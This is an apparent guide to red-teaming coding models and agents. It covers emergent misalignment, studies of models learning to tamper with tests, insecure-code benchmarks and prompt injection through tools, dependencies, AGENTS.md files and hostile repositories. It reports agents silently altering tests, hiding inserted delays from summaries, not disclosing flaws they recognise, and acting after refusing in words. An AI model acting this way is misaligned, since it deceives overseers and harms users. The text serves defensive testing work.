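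Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training, while *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that narrow training activates a persona the model could already represent. Under either explanation, a company that fine-tunes a model on code should rerun its general safety tests.

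These experiments are an extreme case, because a company's own code would normally contain far fewer insecure examples. They measured the effect of deliberately training a model on insecure code, so they don't show that a model which writes insecure code is misaligned. Many models make security mistakes because they lack skill or context.

### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

A developer can cause a similar problem without choosing bad examples. If the developer rewards a model during training whenever its program passes a set of tests, the model may learn to tamper with the tests instead of solving the task. This is called reward hacking.

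Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (November 2025) describes a study with Redwood Research in which models learned to cheat in coding environments from Anthropic's own training. The researchers gave the models information about ways to cheat and chose environments in which cheating was possible. As the models learned to cheat, they also became more likely to deceive people, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage work. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made them behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behaviour persisted when they worked as agents, so a red team that tested only the chatbot would have missed it.

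The researchers also told the models during training that cheating was acceptable. The models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi defends this remedy, arguing that a model can learn how to do something without learning to do it in general, as long as training keeps the two distinct. He doubts that the remedy would work fully on a sufficiently advanced system.

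Because the researchers made cheating easy to learn, the study can't show how often ordinary training produces the same result. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) gives independent evidence about how models learn to cheat. In this test, a model can either solve a mathematical problem or manipulate the program that checks its answer. Khalifa can verify the mathematics separately, so he can count exactly how often a model passes by cheating. Some open-weight models learned to cheat when as little as 1 per cent of the examples copied from another model contained cheating, and the behaviour reappeared in later training that rewarded passing the check. This is evidence that developers can teach models to cheat by accident, but not that cheating leads to wider misbehaviour.

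If an agent alters a test to make its code pass, the payments company needs to fix that fault whatever the agent does in other work. It would also be sensible to check whether the agent deceives people or bypasses controls elsewhere, which the altered test alone doesn't establish.

### Which findings to carry over

The next table turns findings about data and decisions into tests for the payments agent. "Tested" means researchers have run both versions on the same model, "partly tested" means the evidence comes from a related task, and "conjecture" means the link is only plausible.

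| General finding | Software task | Check | Harmless control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a harmful request in chat | The same request, with tools to carry it out | The log shows a forbidden action | A permitted request that needs the same tool | Tested: refusal often fails to carry over |
| It repeats memorised text | Completing code that once contained a credential | The output matches one of the company's cancelled keys | Random keys that were never public | Partly tested: small models have disclosed keys |
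| It shares data for the wrong purpose | Turning a customer's problem into a test case | A planted customer record appears in the pull request | A made-up record that the agent may copy | Partly tested: agents have leaked data in office tasks |
| It yields to a confident user | Reviewing a faulty change that an engineer calls safe | The approved change pays a customer twice on a test copy | A sound change with the same claim | Conjecture |
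| Its answer depends on the wording | Sorting bug reports by urgency | The same bug gets different priorities | The same report submitted twice | Conjecture |
| It treats people differently by name | Reviewing pull requests | The verdict changes with the author's name | The same name submitted twice | Conjecture |

The conjectures could be wrong in either direction. An agent that can run the code might reject a false claim that it would have accepted in conversation. It might also be more likely to approve a faulty change if its instructions stress speed. For bug triage, the team should use faults whose effects it has confirmed by running the code. Otherwise, an agent could pass by giving every report the same wrong priority.

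A team can carry over the type of fault and the conditions that seem to cause it, such as user pressure or a question that is hard to check. It has to measure failure rates and rank models again with the harness and permissions the company will use in practice, and repeat this after any fine-tuning. The team has good reason to run a software test early if the model failed the corresponding test in conversation, but a pass doesn't justify skipping it.

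## Testing the code a model writes

A coding agent can write dangerous code even when nobody tries to mislead it. Suppose an engineer at a payments company asks the agent for a page where customers can look up a refund by its reference number. The agent writes a working page, but the code never checks that the refund belongs to the signed-in customer, so anyone who tries other reference numbers can see other people's refunds. The engineer didn't ask for that check because it seemed too obvious to mention.

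Models learn from public code, some of which is insecure. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports that the resulting flaws often occur in programs that otherwise work correctly. A functional test gives a program the inputs it is meant to handle, while a security test gives it inputs an attacker might choose. The refund page would pass a functional test but fail a security test, so a team needs both.

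### Scoring function and security together

In a hypothetical test, the payments company gives its agent 100 programming tasks. Of the resulting programs, 70 pass their functional tests. The red team attacks those 70 and manages to exploit 28, which leaves 42 that work and withstand the attacks. The company can describe this result in several ways:

- 70 per cent of the programs work.
- 42 per cent are working and secure.
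- The gap between those two rates is 28 percentage points.
- 28 / 70, or 40 per cent, of the working programs are unsafe.

The working-and-secure rate helps a company choose between agents because it estimates how often a task produces usable code. The last figure is more useful to an engineer who has a program that passes its functional tests and wants to know how likely it is to be unsafe.

A security score alone can mislead, since a program that does nothing is hard to exploit. Suppose a second agent produces 30 working programs, of which six are exploitable. The unsafe share of its working code is 20 per cent, half the first agent's, but it has completed only 24 tasks safely, compared with the first agent's 42.

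### One weakness and its repair

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of nearly 1,000 types of software weakness, each with a number. Testers use it to specify which weakness a test looks for. CWE-117, for example, is log injection, in which someone outside a company can write false entries in its logs. This Python function has the weakness:

```python
def record(log, time, message):
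    log.write(f"[{time}] Received: {message}\n")
```

Each message should take up one line of the log. If a customer's message contains a line break, the text after the break appears on a line of its own and can look like a separate entry. A customer could use this to make it seem that an engineer had approved a refund. The repair replaces line breaks with visible symbols:

```python
def record(log, time, message):
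    safe = message.replace("\r", "\\r").replace("\n", "\\n")
    log.write(f"[{time}] Received: {safe}\n")
```

Both versions pass a functional test that records an ordinary message. A security test would send a message containing a line break and check that the log grew by only one line. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) found log injection in nearly all the working code that 32 models wrote for such tasks, regardless of programming language.

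### Four kinds of judge

A static analyser looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, such as a path from user input to a database command. It takes few resources to run, gives the same answer every time and can examine parts of a program that no test reaches. But it misses weaknesses it has no rule for. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an early study of code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the analyser CodeQL found the target weakness in 18.46 per cent of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84 per cent.

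Static analysers also flag harmless code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) warns that they can reward superficial changes that remove a warning but leave the weakness in place. Such changes are especially likely if the agent sees the warnings while it works, so here too the final score should come from a different judge.

The choice of tool can reverse a comparison between human and model code. In *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), the analyser clang-tidy flagged 59.2 per cent of C++ programs written by people and 27.7 to 33.6 per cent of those written by three models. The researchers also ran programs with sanitizers, which detect faults such as memory errors during execution. Among programs with at least one completed test, they found faults in 15.5 per cent of the models' programs and 4.3 per cent of the human ones.

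A security test attacks the running program, and a successful attack is the strongest evidence that a weakness is real. If the attacks fail, the testers have ruled out only the ones they tried. One weakness can also hide another. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes an application that protected credentials poorly and lacked a permission check. The missing check had already exposed the data, so the test for poorly protected credentials found nothing. To validate their tests, the researchers read the code whenever a revised test reported a weakness. If a test never reported one, they planted the weakness and ran the test again.

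A model reviewing code can consider what the program is for, which helps it notice a missing permission check. But its verdict can change with the wording of its instructions, and it doesn't normally see the program run. It may miss a real fault or report one that another part of the program prevents.

Human experts also disagree about whether code is secure. For *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), two software engineers with seven and eight years of experience labelled the same 50 programs using the same definition of "secure". They agreed on only 33 (66 per cent). One considered 30 programs secure and the other only 17. A model judge agreed with one engineer on 74 per cent of the programs and with the other on 72 per cent. Nobody knows which engineer was right about the disputed programs, so this higher agreement doesn't show that the model is more accurate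 than either of them.

The following table summarises the errors to expect from each judge.

| Judge | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | A missing permission check, because there is no suspicious line to match | A risky function that only ever receives fixed, harmless text |
| Security test | A weakness that needs an attack nobody tried | A crash with an unrelated cause |
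| Model reviewer | A fault that depends on how the program behaves when it runs | A missing check that another file supplies |
| Human expert | A small fault in a long change | A weakness that no attacker could reach |

It would make sense for the payments company to run an analyser on every change and have a model reviewer suggest further weaknesses. The team could then write a security test for each serious finding. Experts would be most useful for reviewing the design and settling cases that no test can decide. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that similarly runs tests written by security experts wherever possible and uses a model judge only when no test can give a definite answer.

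### Results from recent benchmarks

Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks in five programming languages. Each task is to write one function from a description of what it should do, with no mention of security. The researchers analysed 100 programs per task from each of 32 models, 380,800 in total, and ran a functional test and a security test on each.

Among the newest flagship models from each family, the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that both worked and were secure ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 94 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs worked, so roughly 30 per cent of its working programs were insecure. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, had about the same gap, but only 69 per cent of its programs worked. Both shares rose by about the same amount between the two models.

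All seven families wrote more working and secure code in their newest version than in their first, but some weaknesses came back. Earlier models used a plain text search for one task, but the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's search term as a regular expression, a type of search pattern. An attacker could tie up a server by entering a pattern that takes an extremely long time to match. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 most common weaknesses.

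Programming libraries also affected security. Among working programs, 73 per cent of those in Go failed to check digital signatures properly, compared with 4 per cent in Python. The Python library will not decode a signed token unless the programmer specifies an algorithm, so nearly every program specified one. A company can likewise give its agent internal functions that are hard to use insecurely.

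Longer tasks can be much harder. In *RealSec-bench* (2026), which uses real code repositories, each model's first attempt was both working and secure less than 6 per cent of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the CWEval results, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) warns against comparing scores across benchmarks with different settings. The choice of tasks alone can greatly affect scores. In *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) report that only 5 to 10 per cent of programs from two small models were free of warnings from the analyser Bandit. But they deliberately generated tasks that tend to produce such warnings, so the result doesn't show how often the models write insecure code in ordinary work.

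*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) describes a good way to find realistic tasks. Its benchmark, SusVibes, uses features that a programmer once implemented insecurely and later repaired. The agent receives a request that describes the feature but doesn't mention security, and the benchmark tests whether the code works and resists the known attack. The payments company could do this with its own past security fixes, provided the agent can't see the repair in the project's history.

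### How ASTRA searches for risky requests

Past mistakes won't cover everything that engineers might ask an agent to do. *ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, August 2025) describes an automated red team that looks for realistic requests likely to make a coding assistant fail. It tests whether assistants write vulnerable code and whether their security guidance reveals how to carry out an attack.

For code generation, ASTRA describes each request by several features. The bug type is the weakness the code might contain, and the coding context is the kind of program, such as a web server or a command-line tool. The task type says whether the assistant should write new code, complete a program or reorganise existing code. Other features, such as data that passes through several functions, make the program harder to follow. An assistant might handle each feature well on its own and still fail on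 a combination.

There are too many combinations to test, so the researchers arrange the values of each feature in a tree. For example, several weaknesses that let untrusted input reach a sensitive function share a branch. If an assistant fails on one, ASTRA treats the others as more likely to cause failures.

The search begins with 3,000 requests sampled evenly from the trees. A panel of language models, specially protected models and Amazon's CodeGuru analyser judges each request. ASTRA estimates the request's risk as the share of the panel that finds a problem. It focuses most on boundary cases, where the panel disagrees. In one such case, CodeGuru flagged a database query that used unchecked input, but some models labelled it safe because a variable had "trusted" in its name.

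ASTRA then tests boundary cases on the target and updates its estimates. In the paper's sampling method, the program counts the successes, *a*, and failures, *b*, for each branch of a tree. To choose the next request, it draws a random number for each branch from a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), and follows the branch with the highest number. The average draw is *a* / (*a* + *b*), so a branch with eight successes and two failures averages 0.8. A branch with one of each averages 0.5, but its draws vary much more, so the program still explores it occasionally. If the target refuses a request, ASTRA can ask the target for its reasoning and use any mistakes in it to write another test.

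Finally, the researchers fine-tune the target model on the failures they found. This can make it worse at harmless work, so they compare the probability it assigns to good answers on ordinary tasks before and after training. They add the tasks where this probability fell most to the training data and train the model again.

ASTRA's attempts succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time on code generation and more than 70 per cent on security guidance, against systems that other teams had strengthened. The paper's abstract also reports that ASTRA found 11 to 66 per cent more issues than existing techniques and that its test cases made safety training 17 per cent more effective. The abstract doesn't break these figures down by model or type of fault.

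The main problem with these results is the judge, a small model that classified code as vulnerable or not during testing. It was trained to imitate CodeGuru's verdicts and explanations written by Claude. Only 20 per cent of its warnings were correct on code from a model trained to reason about safety rules, compared with 90 per cent on code from a system protected by a filter. Xu and colleagues attribute an apparent fall in success against one team mainly to the judge's errors. The standard they used to develop the judge also came from models and an analyser, so a reported issue may be a mistake that these tools share. Retraining on such results could teach a model to pass CodeGuru's checks without making its code harder to exploit.

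These results are better evidence for ASTRA's way of choosing requests than for its exact success rates. In a separate test, removing the coding context from the search lowered ASTRA's success rate against all four small coding models, in one case from 99 to 75 per cent. A red team could keep the search method and replace the judge with security tests that run the code.

The team should also include harmless requests. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a defence called a circuit breaker refused 58 per cent of harmless coding requests and a filter refused 46 per cent, while the model trained to reason about safety rules refused none.

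### Weaknesses copied from existing code

Coding agents read a project's existing files to learn its conventions, and they may also copy its weaknesses. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in the security of the existing code.

In the first experiment, agents using GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 96 tasks, each of which required writing the server side of a web application. The project already contained up to five other applications, which the new one didn't need. Compared with a project that contained no other applications, the share of new programs that worked and were secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the existing applications were insecure, and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure.

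The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in five real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory fault and asked an agent to replace it. Similar code elsewhere in the project followed a secure pattern in one version of each pair and an insecure pattern in the other. Across five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the average success rate was 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91 to 42 per cent.

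The second gap may be larger because agents had to read the surrounding code to complete these tasks. The researchers also chose places where the project contained similar code, so the average effect on everyday programming is probably smaller. They counted a result as a success if the project compiled and one known attack didn't trigger the fault. A program could pass and still do the wrong thing or contain another weakness. But they used the same test for both versions, so the gap is good evidence that agents copy insecure patterns.

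Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them about existing bugs or reminding them to write secure code narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. The web experiment also suggests that agents mainly copy weaknesses relevant to their task, since insecure applications with unrelated weaknesses had little consistent effect.

The agents could often find the faults in their own code. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written, the agents identified the weakness in 69.9 per cent of cases on average. Yet in their final messages on the original task, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never warned the user about it, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 11.8 per cent of cases. In 76.5 per cent of cases, the agents, when asked to explain the code, said they had followed another part of the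 project that was similarly vulnerable. Such explanations can be unreliable, but the paired experiment independently supports this one.

A separate review step therefore seems worthwhile, although the researchers asked the agents to review only faulty code and didn't measure how often they would criticise sound code. The payments company should also fix known weaknesses before giving an agent related work. Otherwise, the agent could base several new refund pages on an old one that lacks a permission check.

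### Packages that don't exist

Programmers often use packages, ready-made pieces of software that they install by name from a public registry. A model may recommend a package that has a plausible name but doesn't exist. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker registers that name and uploads a malicious package, which anyone who follows the model's advice may then install.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) examined 199,840 responses from five models to requests for Python or JavaScript code. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the package names in the responses didn't exist, and 2.2 to 3.4 per cent of responses contained at least one such name. In an earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024, the share of nonexistent names averaged 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open-source ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model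 in the new study, had a rate of 4.8 per cent, but smaller open models may not have improved as much.

All five models invented 104 package names in common, so an attacker might reach users of several models with one package. Registry rules would block some of the names. Attacks seem to be rare so far. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (roughly 1 per cent) within about six months, and at least one of these packages contained malware. Some of the other registrations may have come from researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

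Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported rates about a fifth too high. The largest error came from Python packages that are installed under one name and imported in code under another, which made some correct programs look wrong. Those versions also relied on old package lists. For the latest version, Churilov checked the live registries in November 2026 and compared each package's creation date with the date of the response.

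Models may also avoid some invented package names that users supply. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested a local coding model with ten requests that mentioned made-up packages. The model proposed only one of those names unchanged. In three other cases, it suggested a similar name that was also suspect.

These studies tested suggestions in text, and an agent that searches the registry first may do better. But finding a package in the registry doesn't show that it is safe, because an attacker could have put it there. The internal package store in the payments company's test environment would also be useful in everyday work if it held only approved packages. In tests, any request for a package outside the store would count as a finding for a person to investigate.

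### Faults in whole applications

Two 2026 studies examined complete applications built by coding agents. The studies come from DryRun Security and Theori, which sell security testing and so have a commercial interest in finding faults. Neither study, as reported, compared the agents with human programmers working on the same applications.

DryRun asked Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Google Gemini to each build a web application and a game through a series of pull requests. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one vulnerability. The scans found 143 issues in total, but the final scans of the six finished applications found 53. The agents may have fixed some issues along the way, and the scans may have counted others more than once. DryRun reviewed the code with its own tool, so the study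 isn't independent evidence of the tool's accuracy.

Many of the faults came from protections that agents had written but not applied where they were needed. Every project contained code to limit how many requests a user could send, but no agent had switched it on. In the game, agents wrote a login check for ordinary web requests but left it off a separate connection used for live play. A scanner that looks for dangerous lines of code can easily miss this kind of fault, because each line may be sound. A security test would find the missing login check by trying every connection without logging in.

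Theori scanned 28 applications built with five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to SecurityWeek, some began with a detailed specification and others with a casual request, and Theori used a third group to test whether improving the security of an old application introduced new faults. The scans produced 8,827 detections. Theori removed duplicates and built working attacks to confirm the rest, which left 434 vulnerabilities. That is about 5 per cent of the detections, though many of the others were duplicates rather than false alarms. This is a good reason to distrust any report that counts only raw detections.

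Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports that Theori found few injection flaws, in which a program treats a user's input as a command. The most common problem, at 21 per cent of findings, was code that let users consume too much of a server's time or memory. Faults that let users reach other people's data made up 11 per cent of findings in the small applications and 28 per cent in a large rewritten one. Such faults are easier to introduce when a rule must hold across hundreds of pages than when it applies to a single function.

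Hard-coded secrets and other exposed credentials accounted for nearly half of Theori's critical findings, and DryRun found hard-coded secrets in the code of all three agents. A typical application uses a secret key to sign the token that proves a user has logged in. If nobody has set a key, code written by an agent may fall back on one stored in the program. The application then works normally, but anyone who can read the code can forge a token and log in as another user. A test for memorised credentials wouldn't find the key if the model made it up.

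The payments company can test for this by starting a copy of its refund service without setting a key. The service should fail to start. If it does start, the team can sign a token with the key written in the code and see whether the service accepts it.

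## Testing coding agents that run commands

A coding agent can do damage before anyone uses the code it writes. As it works, the agent installs packages, runs tests and queries databases, and each command takes effect immediately with the agent's permissions. A red team therefore has to test the agent's actions as well as its finished code. The team first works out what could influence each action, then collects evidence of what the agent did.

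### From ticket to pull request

Suppose a customer of the payments company files a ticket because the refund page shows the wrong date. This table shows how the agent handles the task. All the details are invented.

| Step | What the agent reads | Who could have written it | Tool it can call | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the ticket | The description and any attachments | Any customer | Ticket system | The agent posts private information in its reply |
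| Study the project | Code, comments and a file of standing instructions for agents | Engineers, other agents, authors of copied code | File editor | The agent weakens a permission check |
| Reproduce the fault | A customer record, including the delivery note | The customer | Database query | The agent copies records out of their store |
| Install packages and build | Package code and documentation | Outside programmers, or someone who has taken over their accounts | Command line | A stranger's program runs with the agent's permissions |
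| Fix the date and run the tests | Error messages and test output | Any program that the agent runs | Command line and file editor | The agent deletes files or disables a test |
| Open a pull request | Its own changes and notes | The agent, under the influence of everything above | Code repository | A misleading description gets a bad change past the reviewer |

The model keeps earlier text in its input, so a sentence from the ticket can still affect a command four steps later. When the team assesses a step, it should consider everything the agent has read so far. The most urgent tests cover cases where a stranger can write text that the agent reads and the agent can call a tool whose effects nobody can reverse.

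The table also helps the team find privileges that the task doesn't need. Correcting a date doesn't require the deployment token, but the agent holds it throughout, so hostile text at any step could lead to an unapproved release.

Any outside tool needs its own row because the model reads the tool's description and results, and whoever runs the tool controls both. Many agents connect to such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard.

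The team can test whether text from a particular source can direct the agent's actions by planting a harmless instruction there, such as a request to create an empty file with an unusual name, and checking whether the file appears. The team should also run the task without the instruction to confirm that the file doesn't appear anyway. It should then test a serious instruction from the same source, because an agent might create an empty file but refuse to release code.

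### Why the judge needs execution evidence

Execution evidence is proof of what an agent did, taken from logs, commands and file changes. In a hypothetical test, a payments company runs its agent 120 times on tickets in which someone urges it to release code without approval. A judge then compares the agent's replies with the deployment log.

| | Released code | Did not release code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
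| Refused in its reply | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Accepted in its reply | 13 | 67 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 102 | 120 |

The agent released code in 18 of 120 runs, a true failure rate of 15 per cent. Judging only the replies and counting each acceptance as a failure would give 80 of 120, or 67 per cent, and would miss the five releases that came with a refusal.

The formula for correcting a judge's errors wouldn't help here. Acceptance correctly flags 13 of the 18 real releases, a true positive rate of 72 per cent, and wrongly flags 67 of the other 102 runs, a false positive rate of 66 per cent. These rates are so close that the corrected figure would be almost meaningless.

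An agent can run a forbidden command, recognise the problem afterwards and end with a refusal. It can also agree to a request and then fail because it uses the wrong command or lacks a permission. In 67 runs, the agent accepted the request but released nothing. This may have been due more to lack of skill than to caution, and a more capable model might have completed the request. The team should report these runs separately from the 35 in which the agent refused and did nothing.

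In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) disguised unsafe operations as routine testing and debugging. Agents built on open frameworks carried out an average of 73.61 per cent of the operations presented as code. They contrast this with a refusal rate of 44.36 per cent, although the two figures total more than 100 per cent.

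The 73.61 per cent figure comes from disguised requests and the 44.36 per cent figure from direct ones. The lower figure also seems to be mislabelled. In the paper's detailed results, the agents carried out an average of 44.36 per cent of direct requests and refused an average of 33.8 per cent. Unsafe actions therefore rose from about 44 per cent with direct requests to about 74 per cent with disguised ones. The tests with disguised requests also allowed several attempts at each operation, so the disguise may not explain the whole rise.

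Execution evidence is also incomplete, because a check finds only the effects its author thought to look for. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their checks could miss partial harm. An agent might change a start-up file that does nothing until someone opens a terminal, so the team should compare all the files before and after the run and then restart the machine.

### RedCodeAgent

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated red team for agents that run code. An attacker model, GPT-4o mini, chooses among several published jailbreak methods and a tool that suggests other code with the same effect. It stores successful attacks and looks up similar ones when it starts a new test.

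The main experiments covered 27 kinds of risk, such as deleting a sensitive file, with 30 test cases for each. The agents worked in isolated containers that held the files and programs each test needed. A script then checked for the intended effect. In the file test, it first looked for the file. If the file was gone, the attack counted as successful, whatever the agent wrote. The script searched the reply for a refusal only if the file was still there. With this order, the five runs in the payments example where the agent refused but still acted would correctly count as successful attacks.

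| Target | Unsafe action after the original request | Unsafe action after RedCodeAgent's attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 55.5% | 72.5% |
| ReAct agent | 56.7% | 75.9% |
| MetaGPT | 25.0% | 45.6% |
| Cursor | 62.6% | 72.7% |
| Codeium | 61.0% | 69.9% |

The agents often carried out the original harmful requests without any jailbreak, and some jailbreak methods made the attack less effective. AutoDAN, for example, lowered the success rate against OpenCodeInterpreter from 55.5 to 29.3 per cent. A method designed to get a harmful reply from a chatbot can garble the technical details an agent needs to perform the action.

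RedCodeAgent found 82 failures in OpenCodeInterpreter that the four jailbreak methods and the original requests all missed. But at least one of those five approaches worked on 68.6 per cent of the test cases, only about four points below RedCodeAgent's rate, so much of its advantage over any single method comes from having several to choose from. Its memory also helped, since removing it with the test cases in random order reduced the success rate from 70.3 to 61.2 per cent against OpenCodeInterpreter and from 77.8 to 68.0 per cent against the ReAct agent.

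These rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the agents and their models have changed. For Cursor and Codeium, the researchers reused attacks from their main experiments and sent them through the products' ordinary interfaces, so attacks written for those products might have succeeded more often. They also assumed that nobody would review a command before it ran. Only the tests for the 27 kinds of risk had execution checks. A model judged the results on a second set of tests, and on a third, any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success.

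### Attacks through an agent's tools

RedCodeAgent plays a user who asks for something harmful. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead tested Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae with an innocent user and a malicious outside tool.

To attack each agent, the researchers first used a tool of their own to get it to disclose its hidden instructions. They then used what they learned to write indirect prompt injections for the tool's description and results. The user asked only for a maze game. An attempt succeeded if the agent called its command-line tool with the command the attacker wanted.

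This threat model requires the user to connect the agent to a hostile tool. That is plausible because tools on public MCP lists get little vetting. A survey that Xie and colleagues cite examined 67,057 listed servers and found that an attacker could take over 212 by impersonating an absent maintainer and 304 through redirected links.

In the earlier releases, the attack worked at least once on every combination of agent and model. The researchers later tested newer releases of all the agents except Copilot, which wasn't accepting new individual subscribers. The table gives the success rates for four of the agents over up to ten attempts.

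| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5, earlier release | Claude Sonnet 4.5, newer release | Claude Sonnet 4.6, newer release | Gemini 3.1 Pro, newer release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70% | 0% | 0% | Not available |
| Cursor | 100% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Windsurf | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Cline | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The first two columns of results use the same model, so the drops for Claude Code and Cursor must come mostly from changes to the harness. Xie and colleagues say the decisive defence is a design that initially shows the model only the names of tools, so that a hostile description doesn't reach it. But every attempt against Sonnet 4.6 also failed in Windsurf and Cline, which lacked that design. In these tests, either a better harness or a more resistant model could stop the attack.

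Even so, ten attempts without a success are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent. An attempt also counts as a success once the agent makes the tool call. That proves the attacker controlled what the agent tried to do, but a network filter might still have prevented any harm. Guo and colleagues' script checked for the later effect on the files, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable.

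### Two disclosures about hostile code

A coding agent can encounter hostile text without connecting to an unusual tool, because most projects contain code written by strangers. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from NVIDIA's red team, describes a simulated attack on OpenAI's Codex through a dependency, a package that a project needs to work. AGENTS.md is a project's file of standing instructions for coding agents.

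The test project was a tiny program that printed a greeting, and the developer asked Codex to change the wording. Building the project ran the compromised package, which replaced the instruction file. Codex followed the new instructions and added a five-minute delay to the program. It also left a comment in the code intended to keep the delay out of any AI-written summary of the pull request.

According to NVIDIA's summary, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. This is reasonable if the package becomes part of the finished product, since its author could put the delay in the package itself. It is less convincing if engineers use the package only to build or test the software. The package might then never reach customers, but the agent's change to the product could, and that change would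 remain after the company removed the package.

In the second disclosure, on 8 July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute showed that a hostile repository could get Claude Code or Codex to run an attacker's program while checking other people's code for security faults. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, among others, and needed no extra tools or special configuration.

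Both agents were in a mode that automatically runs commands they judge safe and asks a person about the rest. Text in the repository presented the hostile program as a normal part of the review, and the agents wrongly judged it safe. Khlaaf and Milanov informed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, which mentions no reply from either company. Mozilla's 0DIN team had demonstrated a related problem two weeks earlier, when Claude Code ran hostile code while setting up a repository that looked clean, as eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports.

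The AI Now Institute argues that these weaknesses call into question whether agents can ever be suitable for safety-critical and national security work. In an interview with Infosecurity Magazine, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agreed that a better model won't solve prompt injection, but he blamed setups in which one process reads untrusted material, runs commands and has access to a sensitive machine.

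His narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. The demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work, or whether it would succeed against an agent on a disposable machine with no credentials. But it does show that a company shouldn't review a stranger's code with an agent that can reach anything valuable.

### Altered and gamed tests

An agent can go wrong even when everything it reads is trustworthy. If told to make a set of tests pass, it might weaken a test, disable it, or write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The experiments by Anthropic and Khalifa described earlier showed that training can teach models to cheat in this way. Neither measured how often current commercial agents cheat in ordinary work, so a company needs to measure this for its own agent.

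First, the judge should keep a clean copy of the tests where the agent can't reach it and run that copy on the finished code. The judge should also compare the test files, settings and build scripts before and after the run, because an agent can disable a test without editing it.

Neither check detects code written to recognise a test, so the team also needs hidden tests of the same requirement with different values. If the visible tests refund £20 and £50, a hidden one might refund £37. Code that passes only the visible tests may have been written to game them or may simply contain a mistake, so someone has to read it. Suppose that in a set of 100 ordinary tasks, 88 programs pass the visible tests and 79 of those also pass the hidden ones. An engineer reads the other nine and finds that two return stored answers and seven have ordinary bugs. The rate of gaming is therefore 2 per cent, whereas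 counting all nine as gaming would put it at 9 per cent.

Tasks with contradictory requirements put the agent under more pressure. Suppose a ticket says that large refunds need two approvals, but the supplied test expects one to be enough. No honest program can satisfy both, so the agent should report the conflict. These are invented results from 50 such tasks:

| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
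| Reported the conflict and left the test alone | 30 |
| Changed the test and said so in the pull request | 12 |
| Changed the test without saying so | 5 |
| Wrote code that recognised the test | 3 |

The company might accept a change that the agent openly declares, since the reviewer can reject it. By that standard, the agent failed in 8 of 50 runs, or 16 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 29 per cent. This rate applies only to tasks that contain a contradiction. If such tasks are rare at the company, the overall rate will be much closer to the 2 per cent found in ordinary work.

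The team also needs a control task in which the agent should edit the old test because the company has changed its rules.

### What each safeguard prevents

The main safeguards either stop hostile text from reaching the model or limit what the agent can do after reading it.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer privileges | Any action that requires a missing permission | Misuse of the permissions that remain |
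| Separation of untrusted content | A stranger's text influencing a model that has powerful tools | Influence from material the agent has to read, such as code |
| Approval of risky commands | A dangerous command running before someone or something checks it | Approval of a harmful command that looks routine |
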